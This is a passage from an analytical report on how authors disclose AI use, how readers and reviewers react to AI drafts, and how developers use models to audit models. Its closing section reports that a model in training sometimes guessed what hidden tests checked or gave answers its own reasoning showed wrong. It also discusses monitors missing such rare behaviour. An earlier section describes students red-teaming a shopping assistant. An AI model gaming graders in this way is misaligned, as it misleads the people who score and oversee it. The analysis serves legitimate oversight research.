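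Some commercial detectors judge single texts, with varying success. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran one on abstracts submitted to the journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. It wrongly flagged 40 of the 18,467 abstracts from before ChatGPT (0.22%) and flagged 23% of those from 2024. At that error rate, about 26 of the 2,749 abstracts flagged in 2024 would be false positives. But the detector could not distinguish text that a model wrote from text that it translated or edited, which matters because many journals exempt language editing from disclosure.

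Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, had less success with a different detector on articles in *JAMA Network Open*. It flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before generative AI became popular. It flagged only six of the 15 articles whose authors had disclosed using AI for writing. The other nine may have contained too little AI text to reach its threshold.

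### How 0.1% relates to one in 40

He and Bu's study is the source of two widely repeated figures, that 0.1% of papers disclose AI use and that one in 40 papers with signs of AI use discloses it. The 0.1% is a share of all papers since 2023, including those whose authors never used a chatbot. The one in 40 covers only the first three months of 2025. By then 0.43% of papers had a disclosure, and the estimated share of AI content was about 40 times higher, or roughly 17%.

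He and Bu calculated the disclosure rate of one in 40 by dividing one aggregate figure by another, not by checking individual papers known to be AI-assisted. They estimated AI use mainly from abstracts but counted disclosures in a smaller set of full papers. Their estimate also can't distinguish between a few abstracts written entirely by AI and many that it lightly polished. If most of the AI-assisted abstracts were only polished, more than 17% of papers had help and the true disclosure rate was even lower than one in 40. In that case, however, many of the authors who didn't disclose AI use may have broken no rule.

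Wolfrath and colleagues got a similar result by checking individual papers. Their detector flagged 195 articles, of which six (3.1%) included a disclosure that AI was used for the writing. Disclosure was more common in the cancer journals. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes a *Nature* report that less than 25% of their authors disclosed AI use, although the publisher required disclosure for submission.

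### Compulsory questions at medical journals

A compulsory question on the submission form should produce more disclosures than a policy on a web page, because authors have to see it. BMJ Group introduced such a question in April 2024. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*, examined the answers for 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals by early November that year. Authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 manuscripts (5.7%). The share rose from 4.5% in April to 7.3% in October, according to Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today story.

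The JAMA Network journals have asked authors a similar question since August 2023. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts up to May 2025. A longer count, up to October 2025, found declarations in 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts, with the share rising from 1.7% at the start of the period to 6.0% at the end.

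In earlier surveys, between 28% and 76% of researchers reported having used AI in their research. Comparing these figures with the 5.7% disclosure rate probably overstates how much AI use goes undisclosed, because the surveys measured use per researcher, while the disclosure rate is per manuscript. A researcher who used a chatbot for one of her last five papers would count as an AI user in a survey, but should disclose AI use in only one of the five submissions. Some of the surveys also covered uses that never reach a manuscript.

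Even so, researchers probably underreport their AI use. The cancer journals' detector flagged nearly a quarter of abstracts in the same year that 5.7% of BMJ Group's authors disclosed any use. The BMJ team concluded in its preprint, *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions*, that compulsory questions "may have only limited value".

### How the question changes the answer

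Computer scientists disclose AI use much more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) examined papers from two conferences with different rules. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, encouraged authors in 2026 to add a section on AI use to their papers, and 64% of submissions had a disclosure. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, let authors disclose AI use in the paper or in a checklist, and 40% of its accepted papers did so.

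ICLR made statements on AI use compulsory for its 2027 conference. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) read the statements in 160 randomly chosen submissions. All reported using AI, 159 for some kind of help and one only as part of its method.

| Source | Papers | Where authors disclosed | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 published papers, 2023 to early 2025 | In the text, for writing help only | 0.1% |
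| Perlis and colleagues | 82,829 submissions, 2023–25 | Compulsory question at submission | 2.7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 submissions, 2024 | Compulsory question at submission | 5.7% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 3,216 accepted EMNLP papers, 2025 | In the paper or a checklist | 40% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 19,525 ICLR submissions for 2026 | Encouraged section in the paper | 64% |
| Leysen and colleagues | 160 ICLR submissions for 2027 | Compulsory section in the paper | 99% |

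The differences are only partly due to the question. Computer scientists probably use AI more than doctors do, and AI use was more common by the time of the later counts. No study in the table randomly assigned authors to different questions, which would show how much the question matters. A journal could do this easily, since it already controls the form.

The closest comparison within a single journal is for *JAMA Network Open*, and even there the counts differ widely. Perlis and colleagues found that 4.1% of its submissions declared AI use, while Wolfrath and colleagues found a disclosure in 0.2% of its published articles. This gap overstates how much the result depends on where researchers look for disclosures, because the published articles go back to January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and Wolfrath's team counted only help with writing.

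A form that asks only whether the author used AI gets the same answer whether the AI corrected a comma or invented the discussion section. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Aldawsari, 2026) proposes asking for more detail about riskier uses. Authors' own wording can also mislead. The mathematician Hendrik De Bie points out that AI "proofreading" could mean checking the English or checking a mathematical proof.

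A higher disclosure rate doesn't guarantee informative statements. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph statement, word for word, in 95 unrelated ICLR submissions. It denied that AI had any role in the ideas or methods. That may have been true of all 95, but a copied statement is poor evidence of what happened in any one project. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found disclosures in 2.5% of 2,046 papers. These averaged 43 words and mostly mentioned "editing" or "translation".

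Researchers also disagree about which uses should be disclosed. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate 21 tasks from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always necessary to disclose). Generating artificial data scored 4.0. Formatting references was among the five lowest-rated tasks, which all scored below 2.5. Yet Deloitte used a chatbot to format references, among other tasks, for the Australian report that cited invented books.

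### Why mathematicians disclose more

In September 2026, for *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), De Bie checked every new paper posted over five days in two branches of mathematics on arXiv, a site for papers that journals have not yet reviewed. Of the 152 papers, 85 had no statement about AI, six reported not using it, eight reported using it only for language, typesetting or figures, and 53 reported using it for the mathematics itself. Overall, 40% disclosed some AI use. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

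Timing explains part of the difference from medicine. Most of the medical counts end in 2024 or 2025, and AI became far more useful to mathematicians after that. But disclosure hasn't risen this much everywhere. *Lexical Diffusion* reports that 28 of 633 articles in an ophthalmology journal, or 4.4%, disclosed AI writing help between January 2024 and May 2026.

There is little sign that mathematicians face less stigma. The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most prestigious journals, does not consider papers generated with AI. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) was surprised by how many fellow researchers opposed disclosure. Some authors told De Bie that they refuse to name the model they used, though this may be because they don't want to advertise a company's product.

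Credit is a more convincing explanation. If a model finds the key step in a proof and the author doesn't mention it, the author is taking credit for an idea that isn't theirs. Few people would say the same of a corrected sentence. The uses that authors disclose fit this account. Of the 61 mathematics papers that disclosed AI use, 53 had used it for the mathematics, while 87% of the disclosures at the BMJ journals mentioned improving the writing. Mathematicians surely have AI polish their English too, so they may be disclosing only the uses that affect credit. A post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) likewise argues that a researcher who solves a problem with a released model should disclose its role but need not list its makers as authors.

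Researchers may also keep quiet about AI help if admitting it would make a result seem less impressive. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes subtracting from a paper's human contribution everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did that part by hand. Authors would then gain nothing by hiding AI use, provided that referees could tell what the tools can do. If referees relied on authors' own statements instead, authors who hid their AI use would keep credit that honest authors lost.

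The third possibility is that mathematicians risk little by being open because others can check a proof whoever wrote it. Software can check a proof line by line if someone first translates it into a formal language. A wrong number in a medical paper is harder to detect, so a doctor who admits to using AI leaves readers with a doubt they can't resolve. This explanation is plausible but untested. Comparing disclosure in papers with and without machine-checked proofs would be a reasonable test, but De Bie did not record which papers had them.

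Kretschmer's experience as a reviewer for SODA, a leading conference on algorithms, suggests that checking is often harder in practice than in principle. At least 12 of his 42 assigned papers were poor and relied heavily on AI. Experts gave one of them good scores after reading its polished opening pages, without noticing that the later proofs had no substance. Another team admitted that they had never read their own submission. SODA required disclosure, but Kretschmer found the rule too vague to be useful, and authors who broke it rarely faced discipline.

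### Why authors stay silent

Authors who don't disclose AI use most often say they fear a penalty, according to Avi Staiman, who has trained researchers in AI use across Europe and runs a company that edits academic papers. He wrote on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen that one editor or reviewer who dislikes AI is enough to get a paper rejected, so authors with the least influence have the most reason not to disclose. His company now gets a surge of requests to remove traces of AI from text.

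Experiments give some support to the fear of disclosing AI use, since they have found that readers trust people less when they disclose it. Journal records don't show whether editors penalize disclosure. At the JAMA Network, manuscripts that editors rejected without review were more likely to include a disclosure than those they accepted or sent back for revision. The editors may have held the disclosure against the authors, but the papers may also have been worse. The cancer journals also rejected manuscripts with AI-generated text more often before peer review, although most of those authors had apparently not disclosed using AI.

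Other authors don't know whether their use counts. One researcher told Staiman that he reports AI only when it does something he couldn't have done himself. That test sounds sensible, but a reader who sees no disclosure wouldn't know he had applied it. In *Author AI Disclosure*, the JAMA team suggests that differing views of what to disclose may explain the low disclosure rates it found. RheumNow reports that JAMA has since published more specific guidance.

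AI is also becoming part of ordinary software. Microsoft's Copilot comes with many universities' office programs and can draft or search without the author paying much attention to it. The BMJ disclosures included Grammarly, which many people think of as a spellchecker, and a reader of Times Higher Education objected that the speech recognition he uses because of a disability is also AI. If all these tools count, nearly every paper needs a disclosure, but if none do, an author can truthfully report no AI use after having a word processor rewrite a whole paragraph.

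Some researchers, however, deliberately don't disclose their AI use. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 *Nature* survey in which 17% of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47% said they hadn't but would be willing to. He and Bu describe authors' attitude to disclosure as "cautious". A critic named Glynn told *The Scientist* that he considers failure to disclose a lie, and he wanted publishers to drop vague exemptions for "light editing". He is right about authors who understood the rule and ignored it, but the counts don't show how many did so.

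Enforcement would help distinguish researchers who are confused about disclosure from those who are dishonest, but journals rarely attempt it. One medical education journal doesn't ask about AI use because its editors can't screen for it consistently. Authors notice the lack of enforcement, and Staiman reports that some take the risk of not disclosing.

### What this means for safety filings

No comparable count seems to exist for risk assessments, audit reports or licence applications. Researchers need a large set of recent documents and an older set from before ChatGPT, and outsiders usually can't read enough of them. Where both sets exist, the method works outside journals too. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on older parliamentary texts and AI-written versions of them. They found a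 steady rise in undisclosed AI use in the British and Swedish parliaments from 2022.

A regulator could do something similar with its own archive, without publishing any company's documents or accusing a particular company. The main difficulty would be having too few documents. In the example with "crucial", where AI wrote a fifth of the texts, 10,000 documents would give an estimate within about 2.4 percentage points of the truth 95 times out of 100. With 100 documents, the margin would be about 24 points, which is too wide to be useful. Including more words in the analysis would narrow the margin, but an agency that receives a few dozen reactor applications will never have enough documents. Safety documents also reuse standard wording, which may make AI use harder to detect or be mistaken for it.

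Without a count of how often companies disclose AI use, regulators can't assume that companies will disclose it more than researchers do. Companies might, because a false statement to an agency can be a crime, while a researcher who doesn't disclose AI use risks little. But a company also has more to lose if a disclosure delays its plant, and the person who fills in the form may not know what a contractor's software did.

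Until someone measures this, an inspector should infer very little from a missing notice. Suppose AI helped with 40 out of 100 cold store assessments, and companies disclosed it in 10 of those 40, a rate at least as high as in the cancer journals. AI would have helped with 30 of the 90 assessments without a notice, so a missing notice would lower the chance of AI help only from 40% to 33%. At He and Bu's disclosure rate of one in 40, the chance would fall only to 39%.

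If everyone had to answer, including those who used no AI, anyone hiding AI use would at least have to make a false statement rather than simply omit it. ICLR's compulsory section suggests that people will then disclose AI use in large numbers. Nearly everyone answered yes, so the details were more useful than the answer itself. Leysen and colleagues sorted the 159 statements by the largest role AI had played, and found 61 that reported help only with writing and similar tasks, and 24 in which AI had done some of the research largely on its own. An inspector would want the same details about a risk assessment, because using AI to tidy the sentences is much less worrying than using it to decide which hazards to list.

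## Experiments on readers of disclosures and reviewers of AI drafts

Even a detailed and honest disclosure makes a document safer only if readers act on it, and a human reviewer helps only by catching the model's errors. Researchers can test whether readers and reviewers do these things, for example by showing people the same text with and without a disclosure, or by planting errors in AI advice and seeing who accepts them.

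### Trust after disclosure

In 2025 Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona published 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on how people react to someone who admits using AI. According to the university's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less when the designer disclosed it. Trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often.

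In a summary on a University of Arizona website, Schilke and Reimann write that staying silent about AI use and being exposed later erodes trust even more than disclosing it. That gives writers a reason to be honest, but only if exposure is likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a client's trust in a consultant falls by 10 points if the consultant admits using AI and by 20 if the consultant is exposed. Silence then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below one in two. Outsiders can rarely tell who used AI, so a writer who cares only about reputation will usually keep quiet, which fits the low disclosure rates in most journals.

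In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann studied why disclosing AI use lowers trust. They asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who says she uses ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. The 76 who had concerns explained them. Some said this was not common practice, others that she was "taking the easy route" or being insincere. In a later experiment, disclosure made a person's way of working seem less typical, which made the person seem less committed and authentic, and trust fell. A replication showed the same pattern, though the same two researchers ran it.

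If unfamiliarity causes the reaction, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes normal. Schilke and Reimann are unsure whether this will happen. People may well still complain that using AI is taking the easy route, even once it is no longer new.

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found a similar penalty in four experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected others to think less of their competence and motivation if they used AI at work, and others did judge AI users that way. People who got help from a colleague or from other software were judged less harshly, according to *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, so the penalty is not simply for needing help. In a hiring task described on the researchers' poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), people who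 did not use AI themselves hired AI users less often. Familiarity with AI may therefore matter more for hiring than it did for trust in the Arizona experiments.

The penalty can also fall on good work. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed reviewers identical code and varied only the description of how an engineer had written it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Requiring safety advisers to disclose AI use could therefore damage their standing without telling readers anything about the quality of their assessments.

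### Less trust does not always mean more checking

Some loss of trust could be useful. Schilke and Reimann list "costly monitoring" among the harms that follow when trust falls, but monitoring is an inspector's job. If a notice of AI use leads the inspector to open the maintenance records, the disclosure rule has worked, even if the inspector now trusts the adviser less. A trust rating cannot distinguish this reaction from rejecting the whole assessment without looking further, or from thinking less of it and approving it anyway.

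Two experiments on news suggest that a bare "AI-generated" label makes readers more suspicious without helping them tell true stories from false ones. *AI disclosure dilemma*, from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, describes the experiments, which involved more than 4,000 people. The label reduced trust in a story by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false. If readers believed 70% of true stories and 40% of false ones, and the label lowered both figures by 10 points, they would believe fewer falsehoods but also fewer truths, and the gap would still be 30 points. An inspector who reacted this way would become more likely to delay an assessment, by the same amount whether it was sound or dangerous.

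More detailed notices might do better, since they could tell the reader where to look. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared political and lifestyle news with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Not every disclosure lowered trust. The researchers describe a trade-off between readers' wish for more transparency and their trust in AI-assisted news. The study had only 40 participants, and news readers have less reason to check a claim than an inspector deciding whether to approve a plant.

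A regulator could test the effect on its own inspectors. It could plant ten errors in the cold store assessment and randomly assign each inspector a version with no notice, a general notice, or a notice stating that a model had summarised the maintenance records. It would then record which documents each inspector opened, how many errors they found and how long they took. Inspectors given the specific notice might be more likely to check the maintenance records, where they could find the failed valve test. They might also be more likely to miss errors elsewhere, as readers of the disclosure in Deloitte's corrected Australian report could have been. Comparing how many of the ten errors each group found would show whether the notice helped overall.

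### Whom workers blame for an injury

Disclosure can also affect who takes the blame when a document causes harm. In September 2026 TRADESAFE, an American seller of workplace safety equipment, surveyed 514 US workers in industries such as manufacturing, construction and warehousing. Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) reports that respondents saw a safety procedure containing a mistake. The survey randomly presented the procedure as a person's work, an AI draft that someone had reviewed, or an AI draft that nobody had reviewed.

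When the unreviewed AI draft led to a serious injury, 56% of respondents blamed the company's leaders or its safety department, and 9% blamed the employee who handled the document. The share blaming leaders or the safety department was 49% for the human-written procedure and 39% for the reviewed AI draft. If the three groups were about the same size, around 171 people each, the difference between 56% and 49% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 56% and 39% is too large to be easily explained that way.

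The procedure contained the mistake in every version of the story, so the review had failed to catch it. The review still seems to have protected the company's leaders from blame. Some respondents may reasonably have blamed the reviewer instead. But the result suggests that a company can protect itself by adding a review step, even one that finds nothing. Legal liability is different from public blame, though, since a court could ask what the reviewer did.

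Reviews also seem less common to the people closest to the work. Among company leaders, 74% said that someone independently reviewed their AI-drafted safety documents, compared with 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. Leaders may know about checks that others don't see, but safety professionals would normally do those checks. TRADESAFE has an interest in making workplace safety look neglected, and these figures are people's impressions rather than counts of reviews.

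Seventy-eight percent of respondents said that review by a qualified person increases their trust in a safety document. A notice that mentions such a review might therefore make readers check the document less, which is harmless only if the review was good.

### A shopping assistant and 71 student auditors

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) built a system called Human-Agent Audit Collaboration to find out how AI help affects the person doing the checking. Auditing here means trying to provoke failures in an AI system and writing them up, as testers do before a product's release. The audited AI was a shopping assistant that recommends products in conversation. It could fail, for example, by claiming that a herbal supplement manages blood sugar or by ignoring a customer's budget.

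Three AI agents assisted the auditor. The Scenario Generator proposed messages that might provoke a failure, such as a customer asking which supplements their mother can take in place of medication she can't afford. The auditor could send a proposed message, edit it or write a different one. After the conversation, the Detector read the transcript, flagged any failure, and gave its type and severity. The Report Generator then drafted three or four sentences on what had happened and what the assistant should have done. The auditor could change the type, severity and text before submitting the report.

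In February 2026, 71 students on a course at an American university tried the system in class. Most had never done this kind of testing. Each spent 12 minutes looking for failures with the agents' help and 12 minutes without it. About half used the agents first, so that practice would not favour either condition.

The students found more failures with AI help. On average, the share of a student's attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Thirty students did better with the agents, six did worse, and 35 had no success either way. Each student also tried more kinds of attack, 3.3 on average instead of 2.5. But as a group, the students had tried every kind without help too, so the agents mainly spread existing ideas to more people. The agents also narrowed some students' thinking. One noticed starting to write prompts "that followed a similar style" after using a few AI suggestions.

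After the attack, the students left most of the agents' work unchanged. The Detector flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the student's report gave the same type of failure in 264 of those and the same severity in 222. Students submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word. These reports had a median of 52 words, compared with 16 for reports students wrote alone, so they could look more thorough even when nobody had thought about them. One student said that with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

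### How much the unedited reports prove

Nobody checked whether the drafts were wrong, so the 150 reports can't all be counted as failures of review. A student who read an accurate draft and left it alone did what a good reviewer should do. Many of the drafts may have needed no changes, since they were only a few sentences long and described a conversation the student had just had.

The setting also discouraged editing. The students had 12 minutes to find as many failures as they could, so editing a report left less time for the next attack. They were not professionals, and the study describes no penalty for submitting a bad report. A site director who could face prosecution over an ammonia leak has much more reason to read carefully. But the director's job is also harder, because the draft is twenty pages long and describes records and tests the director has never seen.

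The 96% match in failure types is poor evidence that the students believed the Detector. They judged only 51 of the 310 attacks successful, so at least 213 of the 264 matches were for attacks they did not count as successes. They may have disagreed with the Detector's alarm and still left its label on the form. The records may therefore contain labels that the students would not have defended, which would also mislead anyone relying on them.

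The higher success rate is also in some doubt. Students judged for themselves whether an attack had succeeded, and in the session with AI help they could see the Detector's opinion as they did so. Attacks that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in that session and 4.4% in the session without AI help. The students may have learned from the suggested attacks, as Park and colleagues propose. The Detector may also have made them more likely to call an answer a failure. One student said that it "wanted to over report", and students rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical severity with the agents, compared with 14% without. Park and colleagues recommend having experts judge the conversations without knowing which session they came from, which would help settle the question.

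Despite these limits, the study makes a useful distinction between offering people ideas to work through and doing the thinking for them. A student given a suggested attack still had to decide what to try and how to interpret the answer, while a finished report left only the choice of whether to object. At the cold store, a model could give the adviser a list of hazards to investigate or a completed assessment to approve. The list seems safer, though it could still narrow the adviser's search to the hazards a model would list.

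### What practitioners wanted from the records

Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems for online shopping. The interviewees used the tool, looked through the students' reports and explained what they would need before acting on them.

They wanted to see what the auditors had tested as well as what had gone wrong. A report that finds no privacy failures is reassuring if many people looked for them. In the session without AI help, only two of the 71 students tried asking the assistant directly for private information. A reader who saw only the list of failures could mistake a lack of testing for good behaviour. The prototype's dashboard reduces this risk by including unsuccessful attacks. It also shows both opinions when the auditor and the Detector disagree.

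The practitioners also wanted to repeat a successful attack after the developers had tried to fix the problem, which requires the exact messages and enough context to recreate the test. They had questions about the agents too, such as when the Scenario Generator's methods were last updated and whether its attacks were becoming repetitive. One worry was that a model auditing another may share its blind spots. That is a real possibility here, since the agents and the shopping assistant all ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. AI developers face the same problem when their models judge other models.

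Park and colleagues recommend keeping a record of which parts an agent wrote, what the auditor accepted or changed, and which software versions they used. For the cold store, a coverage record would list every test the regulator expects, with either the date and result or a statement that nobody had done it. The record would show that the ventilation test was missing, whereas a well-written report would not mention it. Four people from one industry can't represent every user of audits, but an inspector needs such a record even more, because inspectors can't repeat the tests from a desk.

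### Physicians who received wrong advice

To measure whether reviewers catch errors, researchers must know where the errors are. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which they did. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations and use their usual reference sources.

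Half of the physicians received sound recommendations for all six patients. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six. Other physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the partly flawed advice, and the difference after statistical adjustment was 14.0 percentage points. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with the partly flawed advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, although this was optional.

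The averages cover all six patients, but the errors affected only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians shown the errors must have scored about 23 points lower on the flawed cases, twice the unadjusted gap. Automation bias may not explain the whole difference, though. The comparison group had good advice on those cases, so a physician who spotted and ignored every error would still have had less help than a colleague in that group. A third group without any AI would have shown how much of the loss came from following bad advice and how much from lacking good advice.

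Checking an AI's sources helps less than it should. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

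The worrying cases are those in which the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 such cases where they judged that at least one of the AI's sources supported its answer, compared with two of the 25 where they judged that none did. These numbers are small, and the convincing sources were not randomly assigned, so the questions with apparently supportive sources may also have been harder.

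Still, these physicians had done more than most rules require. They had formed their own opinion first, looked at the sources and considered whether each one supported the answer. A source about a slightly different patient can seem to support a wrong answer, just as a failure rate copied from an older reactor can mislead. A reviewer has to check both that the source contains the claim and that it applies to the case.

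*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgment. Most reviewers of drafts are in the same position, since they start by reading the draft.

Better models won't necessarily make reviewers more effective. A brief by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that people monitor very reliable systems poorly and may miss the few errors that remain. A reviewer who has read a hundred correct drafts has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. An article in Medical Economics reports that when AI alone outperformed humans, having a person double-check it made the results worse. The article attributes this partly to a tendency, strong among experts, to overrule algorithms that are more accurate than they are.

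This is a fair objection to compulsory review of every output, but it is weaker for a risk assessment than for a diagnosis with a known answer. Nobody can easily show that a model is better than an engineer at assessing a particular site, because the serious accidents that would prove one of them wrong are rare. The model also depends on a person's description of the site, and if that description leaves out the staff entrance, even a better model's assessment may miss it.

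### Accountability as a remedy

Courts and regulators often rely on a signature to make people check what they sign. This has some experimental support from aviation. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Kathleen Mosier and others, which found that people who see themselves as accountable for their decisions verify more and show less automation bias. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues also tested accountability as a remedy for automation bias, in two groups of people, in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996).

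However, people do not always feel accountable just because someone holds them accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly scenarios in which trusting the automation could lead them to miss a problem it did not report (an error of omission) or act on a wrong cue (an error of commission). Holding pilots more accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but those who said afterwards that they had felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

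Feeling accountable may have made these pilots check, or careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. A signature box is more like the demand the researchers imposed than the pilots' own sense of responsibility. In *Mata*, Peter LoDuca signed under penalty of perjury without opening the cited cases. The experimental result suggests that a company should not expect much from a new line on a form. It doesn't prove that legal penalties are useless, because an experiment can't threaten anyone with suspension or prison.

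The abstract of Mosier and colleagues' study of pilots also reports that pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An engineer signing a statement about valve tests, and expecting every valve to have passed, could similarly remember seeing forty passes when one of the records shows a failure. A penalty for lying would not prevent this honest mistake, but a log of the records opened, with the result copied from each one, would give someone else a chance to notice it.

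### Rules that ask only for human review

All 150 unedited student reports would satisfy a rule that requires only "human review", since a person had the chance to read and change each one. The wrong diagnoses in the physicians' trial would also satisfy it, since the reviewers there were professionally qualified, had training on AI and other sources to consult, and were completely free to disagree. The experiments do not show that such review is worthless, as Chanda and colleagues' physicians corrected many more answers than they made worse. But the term "human review" leaves open what the reviewer has to do, as it does in the plan for AI-drafted nuclear documents.

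The FDA's demand that an authorised person at Purolea review and clear any AI output has this weakness. The Tenth Circuit's more specific rule requires a human to verify the authorities and quotations, which another lawyer can check again. A similar rule for the cold store could require the second engineer to visit the site and list its main hazards before opening the AI draft. The list would be free of the model's influence, and comparing it with the draft would show what the draft had missed. The engineer would then trace the most important figures back to the test results or data sheets and confirm that each applies to this plant.

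This takes time, so a regulator could limit it to the parts of a document where an error might injure someone. Some companies would still treat the hazard list as a formality, for instance by asking a model to write it. Occasional tests with planted errors would reveal this, because a reviewer who had not looked carefully would miss most of them.

Such tests would also let a company estimate how many errors get past review. If its drafts contain five serious errors on average and a reviewer catches 80% of planted ones, about one error per document will get through, assuming real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. A second reviewer with the same success rate would reduce this to one error in every five documents, but only if the two miss errors independently. Two people who start from the same AI draft will probably overlook the same missing hazard.

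## How AI developers use models to evaluate and document other models

AI developers often use one language model to test another, and then have a model check the report on the tests. If the models are closely related, they may overlook the same problems. Anthropic's nearly 250-page *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, includes an alignment assessment, which looks at whether the model deceives users, helps with misuse or evades human oversight. Other Claude models did much of the work on that assessment.

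### From training transcripts to written findings

In one phase of training, Opus 4.8 attempted a very large number of tasks and received scores for the results, with each attempt leaving a transcript of its reasoning and actions. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand of these transcripts and had the previous model, Claude Opus 4.7, summarise them recursively, first in parts and then by summarising the summaries. Opus 4.7 also rated how surprising or concerning the behaviour in each summary was. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during the training.

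The main finding was that in roughly 0.1% of attempts, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy the grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. For example, it sometimes guessed what a hidden test would check and worked towards that, or gave an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. Anthropic calls this the most concerning trend in the model's training, though it found that Opus 4.8 behaved better overall than earlier models.

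People could not have found this reliably by reading transcripts themselves. At ten minutes each, 300,000 transcripts would take 50,000 hours to read, or nearly 30 years of full-time work for one person. Anthropic says experts spent over 100 hours on the whole alignment assessment. In 100 hours, people could read 600 transcripts. If one in 1,000 contained the behaviour, they would have a 55% chance of seeing no examples.

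Because the behaviour is rare, it is also hard to know how much of it Opus 4.7 missed. If it missed as many cases as it found, about one in 1,000 of the transcripts it passed would contain the behaviour, and a researcher who read 600 of them would probably find at most one case. Opus 4.7 also rated summaries rather than full transcripts, so anything a summary left out could not affect the rating, as with the failed valve test among the cold store's forty maintenance records. Planting transcripts with known misconduct among the real ones would give a better estimate of the miss rate.

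Models also ran the tests that followed training. In 2,600 sessions, an investigator model set up a situation and talked to Opus 4.8, often playing a user. A separate judge model then scored the result on several dozen measures, including deception and important omissions. The investigators were Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual training against harmful requests. The situations came from a list of about 1,300 that people had mostly written by hand. Opus 4.7 also scored about 1,000 conversations on how well Opus 4.8 followed Claude's constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants its models to have.

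Anthropic describes a human process for decisions about catastrophic risk. Subject experts document their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Anthropic discloses which models graded and summarised the evidence, but its description of this process does not cover whether the experts used a model to draft the text.

### Mythos Preview's review of the draft

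Before publication, Anthropic gave a near-final draft of the alignment assessment to Claude Mythos Preview. The model could search many of the company's internal Slack channels, where staff had held most of their discussions about the assessment, and could direct other AI agents to help. Anthropic described the exercise as an experimental way to get additional assurance.

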